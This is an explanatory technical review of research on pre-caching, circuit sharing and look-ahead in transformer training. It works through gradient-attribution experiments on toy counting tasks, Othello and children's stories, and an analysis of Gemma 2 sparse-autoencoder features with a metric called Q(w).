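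The probe direction is a more fundamental limitation, because the method measures movement along *w*, which comes from the finished model. A model might represent the plural along one direction early in training and another later. The mismatch would be large in the first phase, as though the model hadn't yet learned the plural, and the method would attribute the feature to whatever rotated the representation instead of whatever created it. For the same reason, the method can't detect features that appear during training and then disappear. A shift that affects every text equally also lowers the mismatch if it brings the average value closer to the final average, even though a constant carries no information about any text. If the probe predicts the property poorly, the influences measure what moved the model along a direction that has little to do with the property.

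The method also requires a lot of computation. Besides the second training run, each layer and position needs its own backward passes with a stop-gradient, and each probe needs another to find the gradient of the mismatch. Rofin and colleagues had to limit the Othello attribution to the 16 central squares at every fourth move. Most researchers would be unable to do even the second training run for a large language model, so for Gemma 2 they use a substitute, Q(w), that needs only the finished model.

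### Influence and removal

If a component has 27% of the influence, the feature would not necessarily be 27% weaker without it, as the two-position network shows. The table gives the integrated influences for very small steps from *t* = 1 to *t* = 0.3, along with the final weight if training leaves out one component from the start.

| Component | Integrated influence | Share | Final *t* without it |
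|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.0455 | 19% | 0.333 |
| Pre-cached | 0.0665 | 27% | 0.286 |
| Shared | 0.1330 | 54% | 0.250 |

With all three components, *t* moves from 1 to 0.300. The pre-cached component accounts for more than a quarter of that movement, but leaving it out changes the final value by only 0.014, because the other two components keep moving *t* until they balance each other. The shared component accounts for more than half of the movement, yet *t* still falls below 0.3 without it.

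The error can also go the other way. Suppose that later losses produce a faint version of a feature, and the next-token loss then makes it a hundred times stronger because it also helps predict the next token. Nearly all the influence would be direct, but the feature might never have started to form without the pre-cached component. Adam adds a further complication. In the example with pushes of ±10 and +1, Adam would no longer divide by 10 if the immediate loss were removed, so the later losses would move the weight about ten times as far. Influence measures only the pushes in the actual training run, and a different run would have had different pushes.

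Finding out what happens without a component requires training a model without it. Rofin and colleagues use myopic training to block pre-caching, but this removes more than the pre-cached component for any one state. It blocks gradient signals to earlier positions everywhere in the network, including those in the table above that count as direct or shared at "France".

Untied training blocks circuit sharing across a chosen position *m* by using one set of weights for the positions before it and another for the positions after it. The later network can still attend to the keys and values that the earlier one produced, and its losses can still train the earlier network through attention. But a feature that the later network learns for its own predictions no longer appears in the earlier one automatically. Positions on the same side of *m* still share weights, so the method works best when a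 feature is useless everywhere before *m* and useful after it.

Myopic training removes the signal needed to build a circuit across several positions, while untied training keeps that signal, so each network can in principle learn its part. Combining the two prevents anything after *m* from affecting the earlier network's weights. Rofin and colleagues compare the combination to a patient whose brain hemispheres can't communicate, although here information still flows forward from the earlier network to the later one. Any NTP-useless feature that the earlier network still represents must then come from its own inputs, from the next-token losses before *m*, or from chance.

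## Gradient attribution in small models: toy tasks, Othello and children's stories

Rofin and colleagues applied their attribution method to small transformers trained on two artificial counting tasks, on the board game Othello, and on children's stories. They also retrained the models with parts of the training signal blocked. All the models use the GPT-2 design, have four attention heads per layer, and start from random weights.

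| | Counting tasks | Othello | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Width of the residual stream | 128 | 256 | 128 |
| Training steps | 3,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Random seeds | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| What the retraining blocks | Pre-caching, circuit sharing or both | Pre-caching | Pre-caching |
| Features under attribution | Most frequent token, preceding token | Pieces on the board | Grammatical tags, position in the story |

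### Majority and Conditioned Majority

In both counting tasks, each example has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of three, here A, B and C. The first ten are random, for instance:

A C B A A C B C A B

In Majority, the other ten tokens repeat the most frequent token of the first half, which is A in this example. In Conditioned Majority, they repeat the token that most often comes directly after an A. Here C follows A twice, and A and B each follow it once, so the answer is C. In a tie, each output token is a random choice among the tied tokens.

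One attention head can solve Majority by spreading its attention evenly over the first half, because the average of the values then reflects how often each token occurred. Conditioned Majority takes two steps:

1. In layer 1, each position attends to the one before it and records whether that token was A.
2. In layer 2, the position that has to give the answer attends to all the positions with this record and averages their tokens.

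A single layer can't do both, because a head finds a position by its key. In layer 1, the key at the first C reflects only that C and its place in the sequence, since no attention head has yet moved information about the A before it there.

Recording a preceding A doesn't help predict the next token in the first half, because that token is random. Only losses in the second half can train layer 1 to make the record in the first half, and myopic training blocks their gradients. Rofin and colleagues trained models with all four combinations of normal or myopic training and shared or untied weights. The untied models used separate weights before and after the tenth token, so the two halves could not share circuits. The table gives the accuracy on the first token of the second half.

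| Task | Normal, shared | Normal, untied | Myopic, shared | Myopic, untied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
| Conditioned Majority | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.76 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.09 |

About 17% of Majority inputs end in a tie, so accuracy can reach 1.00 only if any of the tied tokens counts as correct. With that scoring, always guessing B in Conditioned Majority would be right about half the time. Guessing based on how common each token is overall would do better, since a common token is more likely to have followed an A. The myopic accuracy of 0.76 is therefore less impressive than it looks and well short of solving the task.

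Untying the weights did no harm under normal training. The model can learn Conditioned Majority without circuit sharing because later losses train the early weights directly. Myopic training fails with or without shared weights. Sharing might have helped it if the model had learned from the second half to record preceding tokens at every position, but that record has little use there. GPT-2 also learns a separate vector for each position, so a head that learns to attend from position 10 to position 9 won't automatically attend from 5 to 4.

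Rofin and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the relevant feature after the first layer. In Majority, this was the most frequent token so far, and in Conditioned Majority, it was whether the preceding token was A. In the first half, the probes did worst on models that were both myopic and untied, and better on models that allowed either pre-caching or circuit sharing. Probes can score above zero even on the worst models, because an untrained attention head also averages the preceding tokens, and a probe can read something about their frequencies from that average.

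The attribution results for Majority fit this picture well. In the first half, the influence on the most-frequent-token feature is mostly shared. At the tenth token, where predicting the next token first requires the feature, the direct component becomes dominant. Attending evenly works the same way at every position, so a head that learns to count for the second half will also keep a running count in the first.

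The results for Conditioned Majority are more mixed. With untied weights, the model learns to represent a preceding A through pre-cached influence, as expected. With shared weights there is no clear pattern, and Rofin and colleagues suspect that the model learned a less robust shortcut from gradients in the second half.

The task is so small that a model could plausibly have memorised part of the answer. With three tokens and ten places, there are only 59,049 possible first halves. The models trained on 102,400 examples, so roughly four in five test inputs would also have occurred in training. Near-perfect accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model uses the two-step circuit. The failure of the myopic models is more informative, because they had the same opportunity to memorise.

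### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap at least one opposing piece in a straight line between the new piece and another of the player's pieces, and every trapped piece changes colour. The model receives only the list of squares filled so far and has to predict the next one.

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that a model trained to predict Othello moves represents the state of the board. Keyon Vafa and colleagues later found the representation fragile, especially when distinguishing boards that allow the same next moves. Rofin and colleagues try to explain both findings through the training signal.

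The Othello games were generated by choosing at random among the legal moves. The best possible prediction therefore gives every legal move the same probability, and the board matters only because it determines which moves are legal. An occupied square is called useful if flipping its piece would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise.

Suppose it's Black's turn, and a row contains an empty square, a white piece and a black piece, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white piece. If that piece were black, the row would no longer allow the move, so the white piece's square is useful unless another line makes the same move legal. If every line through a piece is full, flipping it can't affect any legal move. Its square is useless for now, although the piece may change colour again or help trap others later.

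This test misses some information that the model needs. If two separate lines each make a move legal, flipping a piece on one line leaves the move legal because of the other. The test can therefore classify the pieces on both lines as useless, even though the model needs information showing that at least one line is intact.

The model trained on 5.12 million games in a single pass. Rofin and colleagues fitted one probe for each square and used it whether the square was useful or useless on a given board. They computed the influences separately for the two cases and left out empty squares. These are the 95% confidence intervals for each component's influence over all of training. A positive value means the component helped the feature develop.

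| Component | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The combined influence is positive for useless squares, which explains why probes can recover them. It's roughly twice as large for useful squares, which explains why the model represents those better. Measured between interval midpoints, the difference in combined influence is about 8.4. The direct component differs by 8.6, while the differences in the other two components are smaller and nearly cancel. The model therefore represents useful squares better mainly because of the immediate loss, which helps build representations of useful squares and has no clear effect on those of useless ones.

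For useless squares, the midpoints are about 6.4 for the shared component, 1.8 for the pre-cached component and −1.0 for the direct component. Rofin and colleagues attribute the coherence of the board representation to both pre-caching and circuit sharing, but the shared component is more than three times as large as the pre-cached one. Some of the shared component could still be pre-caching through other positions or layers. For useful squares, the interval for pre-cached influence includes zero, so there is no clear evidence that pre-caching helped form their representations.

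Probes recovered the state of useful squares better than that of useless ones in every layer, and the gap widened with depth. Rofin and colleagues think this is because the deepest layers contribute more to the immediate prediction. The architecture supports this explanation, since higher layers have fewer attention layers above them to carry gradients back from later losses.

Myopic training gives more direct evidence that the board representation depends on later losses. The myopic Othello model trained much less stably, never matched the normal model's performance, and represented the board much worse. But a model that plays worse overall might represent the board worse for many reasons, so this result doesn't show how much pre-caching contributes to any one square.

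The confidence intervals come from one random seed, so they can't include variation between training runs. They presumably reflect variation across squares and moves, and neighbouring squares in one network are hardly independent. If so, the true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows. This matters most for the direct component, where the intervals for useful and useless squares are only 0.11 apart.

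The attribution covers only the 16 central squares, which may not be typical. Four of them are occupied from the start, and central pieces can change colour many times. A corner piece can never change colour because it can't be trapped between two opposing pieces, so a model could represent a corner just from which player moved there.

The results at individual moves were noisy. The direct component seemed to become less important relative to the pre-cached one as the game went on, but Rofin and colleagues say this needs more experiments. The trend would be surprising, because by move 56, the last one they measured, only a few later predictions remain to supply a pre-cached signal.

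### Children's stories

For natural language, Rofin and colleagues used TinyStories, a collection of stories that GPT-4 wrote in language a young child could understand. They took 64 consecutive tokens from a random place in each story and trained ten normal and ten myopic models. The average loss was 2.53 ± 0.10 for the normal models and 3.29 ± 0.02 for the myopic ones. This myopia gap of 0.76 means that the normal models gave the true next token a little over twice as much probability as the myopic models did, using the geometric mean over tokens.

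They then looked for features that might explain the gap. Twenty came from automatic grammatical analysis. Ten of these were part-of-speech tags, which mark a word as a noun or a verb, for example, and ten were dependency tags, which mark its role in the sentence, such as subject or object. The twenty-first feature was the token's position in the full story, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. The model receives only a stretch from a random place in the story, so it has to infer this position from the content. "Once upon a time" clearly suggests the beginning, but most stretches contain weaker clues.

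Probes for grammatical tags did about equally well on the normal and myopic models. In the normal models, Rofin and colleagues measured influence at positions 30 to 39 and found that direct influence on the tags was significantly larger than pre-cached influence in all four layers. The two methods agree, which is good evidence that a small model can learn simple grammar from the immediate loss alone. This makes sense because knowing whether the last word was an adjective or a noun helps a great deal in predicting the next word.

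Position in the story gave a different result.

| Layer | Larger influence | One-sided *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | Pre-cached | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | Pre-cached | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | Direct | 0.049 |

The results favour pre-caching only in layers 2 and 3. Layer 4 is the last layer, so its pre-cached component must be zero, and the test there shows only that direct influence was slightly positive. The test statistics for this feature match 100 pairs of values per layer, or ten positions in each of ten models. Positions 30 to 39 of the same model probably behave alike, so there may be little more than ten independent comparisons. A one-sided test of this kind on ten pairs can't give a *p*-value below about 0.001, so the tiny values in the table overstate the certainty.

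A plausible reason that later losses matter more here is that whether a story is near its end affects nearly all the words that follow, though most of them only slightly. Each of positions 30 to 39 has between 24 and 33 later predictions in the window, and their small benefits add up. Unlike the sines or the preceding A, this feature also has some use for predicting the next token. Both the next-token loss and the later losses seem to support it, with the later losses contributing more in the middle layers.

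The pre-cached influence on the story-position feature also began at a particular stage of training, rather than building up evenly. Rofin and colleagues take this as a hint that the model was developing a circuit around the feature, though they didn't identify the circuit.

They conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching. Blocking the later signal greatly increased these models' loss, but loss doesn't measure coherence. Story position is the only feature they found with more pre-cached than direct influence, and it's unlikely to account for the 0.76 gap in loss by itself. Features that track characters and objects are obvious candidates for the rest, but the experiment didn't include any.

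### Why the two myopia gaps differ

The gap of 0.76 is more than six times the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2 on web passages. Both experiments started from random weights and used 64-token texts, but they differed in most other respects.

| | Children's stories | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal loss | 2.53 | 3.28 |
| Myopic loss | 3.29 | 3.40 |
| Myopia gap | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Layers | 4 | 12 |
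| Width of the residual stream | 128 | 768 |
| Different training texts | 256,000 | 4.6 million |
| Passes through the data | 4 | 1 |
| Training steps | 1,000 | About 9,000 |

Excluding the token and position vectors, the story model has about a hundredth as many weights. If the Pythia trend held for such small models, this should have made its gap smaller. But the number of layers could have the opposite effect. When earlier positions haven't prepared anything, the current position has to compute more itself, and a 12-layer network has more steps in which to do so.

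The data could explain part of the difference. Children's stories repeat the same names and objects and follow familiar plots, so a model gains a lot from tracking what has happened. Tracking this may help less within 64 tokens of web text. Comparing each gap with the total benefit of context, as Wu and colleagues did, would help, but Rofin and colleagues don't report the loss of a model without context.

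The myopic model's sharp failure on random tokens may not carry over to stories. To repeat a name, a model can find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. This takes the same kind of two-layer circuit as Conditioned Majority, because each position has to record the token before it. In ordinary language, though, the preceding token also helps predict the next token, so recording it is useful even to a myopic model.

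Short training could also explain the gap between the myopic and normal models. After 1,000 steps, the story models had processed about 1.02 million texts, counting repeats, compared with 4.6 million for GPT-2. If myopic models just learn more slowly, the gap would shrink with longer training. The myopic loss was much higher from early on, but the training curves don't show where the two losses would end up. The normal models also varied five times as much between seeds as the myopic ones, which might mean that some normal models were still learning a useful circuit.

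The implementation could matter even more, because Rofin and colleagues describe cutting the gradient after the key and value matrices, while Wu and colleagues cut it before them. For a head's value matrix, the gradients from the loss at position *i* would then be

$$\text{cut before: }\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,h_j^{\top}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial y_i}\qquad\qquad\text{cut after: }a_{ii}\,h_i^{\top}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial y_i}$$

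where $h_j$ is the state that the layer reads at position *j*. At position 30, cutting after the values would remove 29 of the 30 terms. The key matrix would lose its training signal from earlier positions in the same way.

Such a model could still use context, because its queries would learn to work with whatever keys it had, and the matrix that follows attention would learn to use the values. But the key and value matrices would never learn which information from earlier positions is worth passing on. This would raise the loss in addition to the increase from losing pre-caching, so the loss would overstate the myopia gap as Wu and colleagues defined it.

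It's unclear whether Rofin and colleagues actually trained the models this way. They present the procedure as the one Wu and colleagues proposed, so the description may just be loosely worded. The perfect myopic score on Majority doesn't resolve this, because a head that attends evenly needs no trained keys, and even random values usually preserve enough information to count three tokens. Conditioned Majority doesn't either, because its two-layer circuit lacks a training signal no matter where the gradient is cut.

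The cause of the larger gap is therefore still unclear. Training the same story model with the cut on either side of the key and value matrices would show how much of the 0.76 comes from where the cut is placed, and training both versions for longer would show how much comes from stopping at 1,000 steps. The influence measurements for Othello and the stories are unaffected because they come from normally trained models.

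## Pre-caching and look-ahead measured in Gemma 2

Measuring influence requires repeating the original training run exactly, which almost nobody can do for a large language model. Google trained Gemma 2 2B, an open model with more than two billion weights, on about two trillion tokens and hasn't published the data. Storing the three gradient components during the original run would have taken more than 24 gigabytes for a single training step at one layer and position.

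Rofin and colleagues therefore work with the trained model alone. They remove a feature at one position and measure how much the model's predictions change at that position and at later ones. Q(w) is the total change at later positions divided by the change at the original position. A feature with a high Q(w) matters mostly for later predictions, and they treat it as pre-cached. They use Q(w) to find which features of Gemma 2 are pre-cached and to test whether those features account for look-ahead.

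### Sparse autoencoders

Ordinary text has no obvious list of properties to probe for, as Othello does with its squares, so Rofin and colleagues took their features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns to rewrite each state as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A few should be enough because a model is likely to need only a few concepts at a time (Google DeepMind, 2024). For example, it will draw on relativity when it answers a question about Einstein, but probably not when it writes about omelettes. The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one means.

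In notation close to that of *Gemma Scope 2*, a technical paper on networks of this kind, the autoencoder turns a state *r* into a list of activations *f*, and then turns the list back into an approximate state:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,r+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat r=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function σ sets weak activations to zero, so only a few features are active at any token. Each feature has two directions, which may differ. One is its row in the encoder matrix, which the autoencoder uses to detect the feature. The other is its column in the decoder matrix, which the autoencoder adds back to the state.

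The autoencoder came from Gemma Scope, a collection that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained on all layers of Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoder has 16,384 features and covers the residual stream at layer 15, a little over halfway up the model's 26 layers. The residual stream has only 2,304 dimensions, so many of the features' directions must overlap.

### Measuring Q(w)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the model originally gives token *t* the probability *p*(*t*) and gives it *q*(*t*) after the feature is gone, the divergence is

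$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Write $d_j$ for the divergence between the original and altered predictions at position *j*. If the feature disappears at position *i*, then

$$Q(w)=\frac{\sum_{j>i}d_j}{d_i}$$

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose that in "The capital of France is, everyone agrees, Paris", a feature at "France" carries some information about "Paris", and that removing the feature changes only two predictions. For simplicity, the example treats all the wrong tokens as one alternative.

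| Prediction | Probability before | Probability after | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is", made at "France" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.022 |
| "Paris", made at the second comma | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.226 |

Dividing 0.226 by 0.022 gives a Q(w) of about 10, so the feature matters about ten times as much for later predictions as for the immediate one.

Rofin and colleagues used Neuronpedia, a public database of autoencoder features, to collect texts in which each real feature is highly active, and discarded texts that were too similar to each other. In each remaining text, they found the token where the feature was most active and kept the ten tokens after it. They set the feature's activation to zero at that token, rebuilt the state with the decoder, and ran the rest of the model on the rebuilt state. They then averaged the resulting scores over the texts. They excluded features whose removal changed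 the predictions by less than 0.05 in total, averaged over texts, which left 14,565 features.

Two parts of this procedure make Q(w) too low for some features. A feature that records an open bracket may have its main effect when the bracket closes 30 tokens later, which is outside the window. A feature that marks a text as French is probably active at almost every token, so when it is removed at one token, later positions can still get the information from neighbouring tokens.

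The rebuilt state is a further source of error because it differs from the original even when every feature is kept. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* cites evidence that part of this error remains however many features an autoencoder has. If the rebuilt state is compared with the untouched model, every divergence includes the effect of the reconstruction error as well as that of the missing feature. Comparing two rebuilt states, one with the feature and one without, would avoid this, as would subtracting only the feature's direction from the original state. Rofin and colleagues describe the subtraction method when they summarise their procedure in the main text, but in their more detailed description the decoder's output replaces the whole state.

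### From changed predictions to training influence

Q(w) describes what happens in a finished model, whereas influence is how much a gradient component moves a feature towards its final value during training. Rofin and colleagues prove that Q(w) approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence.

In the finished model, both influences are zero because the feature is already at its final value. The proof therefore considers a hypothetical model that is identical except that the state at position *i* has moved a distance Δ along the feature's direction *w*.

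1. The direct and pre-cached signals both reach the weights through *r*. Each influence therefore has the form $\Delta\,w^\top JJ^\top g$, where *J* holds the derivatives of *r* with respect to the weights, and *g* is the gradient at *r* of either the immediate loss or the later losses.
2. Treat the matrix $JJ^\top$ as a single number λ. The influence becomes $\lambda\,\Delta\,w^\top g$.
3. To a first approximation, $\Delta\,w^\top g$ is the amount by which the loss rose when the feature moved.
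4. If the model's original predictions were exactly the true probabilities, the average rise in loss equals the KL divergence.
5. The same λ appears in both influences, so it cancels when one is divided by the other.

This gives

$$\frac{I_{\text{pre-cached}}}{I_{\text{direct}}}\approx\frac{w^\top g_{\text{later}}}{w^\top g_{\text{now}}}\approx\frac{\sum_{j>i}d_j}{d_i}=Q(w)$$

Treating the matrix $JJ^\top$ as a number is the weakest step. The matrix has 2,304 rows and columns, and it describes how a change to the weights that moves the state in one direction also moves it in others. Replacing it with a number is correct if *w* is an eigenvector, a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. But the matrix is symmetric, so if its eigenvalues all differ, it has only 2,304 such directions, all perpendicular to each other. An autoencoder's 16,384 overlapping feature directions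 can't all be eigenvectors unless the matrix scales nearly all directions by the same factor.

Two dimensions are enough to show how far off the result can be. Take these invented values:

$$JJ^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\quad w=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad g_{\text{now}}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad g_{\text{later}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

With the matrix replaced by a number, the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence is 0.2. With the real matrix, it is 0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.2. The later losses push mainly on the second coordinate, but a change to the weights can't easily move that coordinate without also moving the first. The shortcut therefore makes the feature look mostly direct, even though later losses influence it more than the immediate loss does.

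The shortcut may be reasonable for many features. In a standard transformer, the last weight matrix that writes to the residual stream before the chosen point can move the state equally easily in every direction, so its contribution to $JJ^\top$ acts like a single number. Matrices in lower layers contribute something similar, but the layers in between distort it. One could measure the error in the small Othello and story models, where the actual influences are known and Q(w) would be easy to compute, but Rofin and colleagues don't report this comparison.

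When the model's predictions are correct, a small change to the state raises the loss in proportion to the square of the change's size, so a first-order (straight-line) estimate from the altered state gives twice the true rise. This doubling affects the immediate and later losses equally, so it cancels in the ratio. The cancellation is not guaranteed for larger changes, and removing a feature at the token where it is most active is about as large a change as its texts allow.

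The assumption of perfect predictions matters more, because KL divergence can't be negative. Suppose a model gives a token a probability of 0.9 when the true figure is 0.7, and removing a feature lowers the model's figure to 0.8. The average loss falls by 0.125, so training would push against the feature. But the KL divergence is 0.037, which under the proof would count as training pushing for the feature. In the Othello results, the interval for direct influence on useless squares reached well below zero, and Q(w) can't represent a component that opposes a feature. Measuring the change in loss on real text would solve this, though the results would be noisier.

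Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect approximation would apply only near the end of training. It would show which losses would restore a feature if it were removed from an otherwise finished model. Q(w) could be low even for a feature that later losses created early in training, if the model then came to rely on it for the next token. It is therefore safer to use Q(w) to measure what a feature does than to infer which losses created it.

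### Code at both extremes

The values for Gemma 2 run from 0.002 to about 13,700. The table shows some features from each end of this range and one from the middle, with shortened versions of their automatically generated descriptions.

| Q(w) | Description |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | HTML or CSS that refers to scripts and stylesheets |
| 0.006 | French pronouns and their conjugations |
| 0.011 | The article "An" |
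| 0.663 | Poverty and marginalised communities |
| 757 | Colons or punctuation marks |
| 1,854 | Software permissions and licensing terms |
| 3,309 | Code structure and control flow |
| 13,711 | Programming terms, particularly class and method definitions |

Some of the low values are easy to explain. The word after "an" almost always begins with a vowel sound, and a French pronoun limits which form of the verb can follow, so both features should matter mainly for predicting the next token.

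Many of the extreme features concerned programming or the formal structure of text, so Rofin and colleagues tested whether this pattern held for the whole set. They had GPT-4.1 nano judge from each feature's description whether it related to code or maths, or to syntax or text structure, and counted it as formal if it met either criterion. They then modelled Q(w) as log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of the logarithm was 1.63 ± 0.03 for formal features and 1.23 ± 0.02 for the rest. Under this model, about 95% of formal features lie within a factor of 24 of their median, compared with a factor of 11 for other features.

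They also checked this result without the descriptions. For each feature, they added its direction, multiplied by ten, to the residual stream at every token while Gemma 2 wrote 64 short samples with no prompt. They counted the punctuation marks in each sample and used another language model to decide whether it was code. Adding features with high Q(w) produced more code and punctuation than average, while adding features with low Q(w) did not. The spread of Q(w) was also wider among features that produced more code or punctuation, but the differences were smaller than when they used the descriptions.

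| How the features were divided | Spread in the more formal group | Spread in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| By description | 1.63 | 1.23 |
| By amount of code produced | 1.48 | 1.43 |
| By amount of punctuation produced | 1.52 | 1.35 |

Rofin and colleagues interpret the concentration of code as a sign that formal tasks need pre-caching, because a model has to track something like a program's tree structure. This is plausible for features at the top of the range, but it doesn't explain those at the bottom, where the later effects are a tiny fraction of the immediate one. The wider spread means that formal features are overrepresented there too.

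Another explanation is that Q(w) is a ratio, which becomes large when its denominator, the immediate effect, is small. In the invented example about Paris, removing the feature lowered the probability of "is" from 0.70 to 0.60, and Q(w) was about 10. If that probability had fallen only to 0.69, the immediate divergence would have been 0.00024 and Q(w) about 960, with the same effect on "Paris". For the top feature in Gemma 2, a total effect of 1 across all the predictions would imply an immediate effect of about 0.00007. The value of 13,700 therefore mostly reflects how little the immediate prediction changed. It is also far too high for the log-normal model. For a formal feature, it would be almost six standard deviations above the median even if the median were 1.

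Averaging can make this worse. Suppose removing a feature has a later effect of 0.1 in each of three texts, and immediate effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.0001. The ratios of later to immediate effect are 1, 1 and 1,000, which average 334. Dividing the total later effect by the total immediate effect gives 1.5. The procedure, as described, seems to average the ratios. If so, a single text can determine a feature's place in the ranking.

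Code is especially likely to produce small denominators because so many of its tokens are predictable. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and a feature raises the score of one by 1 before the model converts scores into probabilities. If the two are equally likely, removing the feature gives a divergence of 0.12. If the model gives the favoured token a probability of 99.9%, removing the feature gives a divergence of only 0.0007, about 170 times less. A feature that affects the scores of the next token and one later token equally would then have a Q(w) of about 170 if the next token was the near-certain one and the later token was evenly split, and about 0.006 if the two were swapped.

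Predictability could thus put features for code at both ends of the range, along with features for standard licensing text, which programmers copy word for word. The descriptions don't help distinguish the two explanations, because they summarise the texts in which a feature is active, not what the feature does there.

A high Q(w) is still valid as a ratio of influences. A nearly certain prediction sends back almost no gradient, so the immediate loss has little influence on the feature in those texts. The model may also have spare capacity at such tokens, as it did at the filler zeros in the multiplication task, and use it to prepare for harder ones. But a high value can also mean only that the next token was obvious. Comparing features only at tokens of similar certainty would show how much of the pattern remains.

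### The features behind look-ahead

If look-ahead comes from pre-caching, the features with high Q(w) should best reveal later tokens. Rofin and colleagues tested this with a method similar to one of the linear probes in *Future Lens*. They trained a matrix $W_{\text{LA}}$ to transform the layer-15 state at one position into a vector that Gemma's own output step could convert into a later token. They trained a separate matrix on text from the Pile for each distance, from one to five tokens beyond the next token.

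The next step was to find out which directions in the state each matrix relies on. Singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into a set of perpendicular input directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies them:

$$W_{\text{LA}}=U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of *V* are the input directions and the diagonal of Σ holds their strengths. Take the strongest *m* directions, $V_m$. If *e* is a feature's encoder direction, its projection onto the space they span is $V_mV_m^\top e$, and the alignment of the feature with the look-ahead matrix is the cosine of the angle between *e* and this projection:

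$$A_m(e)=\frac{\lVert V_m^\top e\rVert}{\lVert e\rVert}$$

An alignment of 1 means the encoder direction lies entirely in the span of the strongest *m* input directions, and 0 means it is perpendicular to all of them. A random direction has an alignment of about $\sqrt{m/2304}$, or 0.21 for *m* = 100, so only differences between features are informative.

Rofin and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between alignment and Q(w) across all the features, for every value of *m* and all five distances. The correlation was negative for every look-ahead matrix, meaning that features that matter mostly for later predictions tended to be less aligned with the matrices than features that matter mostly for the immediate one. They call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis and conclude that look-ahead comes from similarities between the features needed at different positions, rather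 than from implicit planning.

The result counts against the simplest version of the pre-caching explanation, in which a model stores guesses about later tokens for use at later positions, and probes detect those guesses. That version predicts a positive correlation. But the sign of the correlation doesn't show how strong the relationship is. With 14,565 features, a correlation of −0.02 would be statistically significant if the features were independent, and one of −0.2 would account for only 4% of the variation in ranks. Some pre-cached features could also contribute a lot to look-ahead even though the overall correlation is negative.

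### Whether the correlation supports breadcrumbs

Q(w) is a ratio, so its correlation with alignment could come from either the later effects or the immediate effect. The following example uses two features with invented values.

| Feature | Immediate effect | Later effects | Q(w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.100 | 100 |

Feature A matters twice as much as B for later predictions, but its Q(w) is a hundred times lower. If the look-ahead matrix relies more on A, this adds to the negative correlation even though A is the more important feature for later positions. Correlating alignment with the immediate and later effects separately would show whether this happens. For now, the evidence supports the claim that features with a relatively large immediate effect carry more look-ahead, but not the claim that features important to later positions carry less.

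It makes sense for the matrices to rely on features that help with the next token, because those features can also carry information about later tokens. As with the probes on GPT-J, a matrix can predict "York" from a feature that is there because it helps to predict "New". This fits the breadcrumbs hypothesis in one respect, since the information about "York" is a by-product of predicting "New". Under the hypothesis, later positions also benefit from the by-product. The example doesn't show this, because "New" is already in the text when the model has to predict "York", and the model can use it directly.

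Pre-caching also needn't involve storing a future token. In the sine task, the network pre-cached $\sin(10x_n)$, which isn't itself an output. A code model might similarly store the indentation depth or a variable's type. Such features could be essential to later predictions while revealing little about the token after next. This strengthens the finding that pre-caching and look-ahead are separate phenomena. It also means that pre-caching could be common and important even if probes for future tokens don't detect it.

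Using a linear matrix also limits the result. The learned prompt in *Future Lens* did much better than the linear probes. It had the advantage of seeing the true intervening token, but some of its lead may reflect information that a linear readout can't extract. A linear method favours features already close to the form the output step uses, and those are likely to have a large immediate effect. The negative correlation therefore applies to linearly readable look-ahead, which most other probing studies have also measured.

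The two quantities in the correlation also use different directions for the same feature. Removing a feature changes the state along its decoder direction, while the alignment uses its encoder direction. Using the encoder direction is sensible because the encoder and the look-ahead matrix both read from the state. But encoder directions also have to avoid responding to other features that overlap with the one they detect. Suppose one feature writes along (1, 0) and another along (0.8, 0.6). An encoder that responds to the first but not the second could read along (0.6, −0.8), which is 53 degrees away from (1, 0). A look-ahead matrix could respond strongly to (1, 0) and still have only moderate alignment with that encoder. This mismatch probably adds noise, but there is no obvious reason for it to produce a negative correlation by itself.

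Circuit sharing limits what Q(w) can show about where look-ahead comes from, because Q(w) compares only direct and pre-cached influence. It leaves out the shared component, which was the largest of the three for useless squares in Othello. A Gemma 2 feature may therefore have developed mainly because it was useful at other positions, whether its Q(w) is low or high. The correlation is still evidence of how the finished model uses its features. But the breadcrumbs hypothesis is about why training produced those features, and testing it would require measuring influence over a whole training run.

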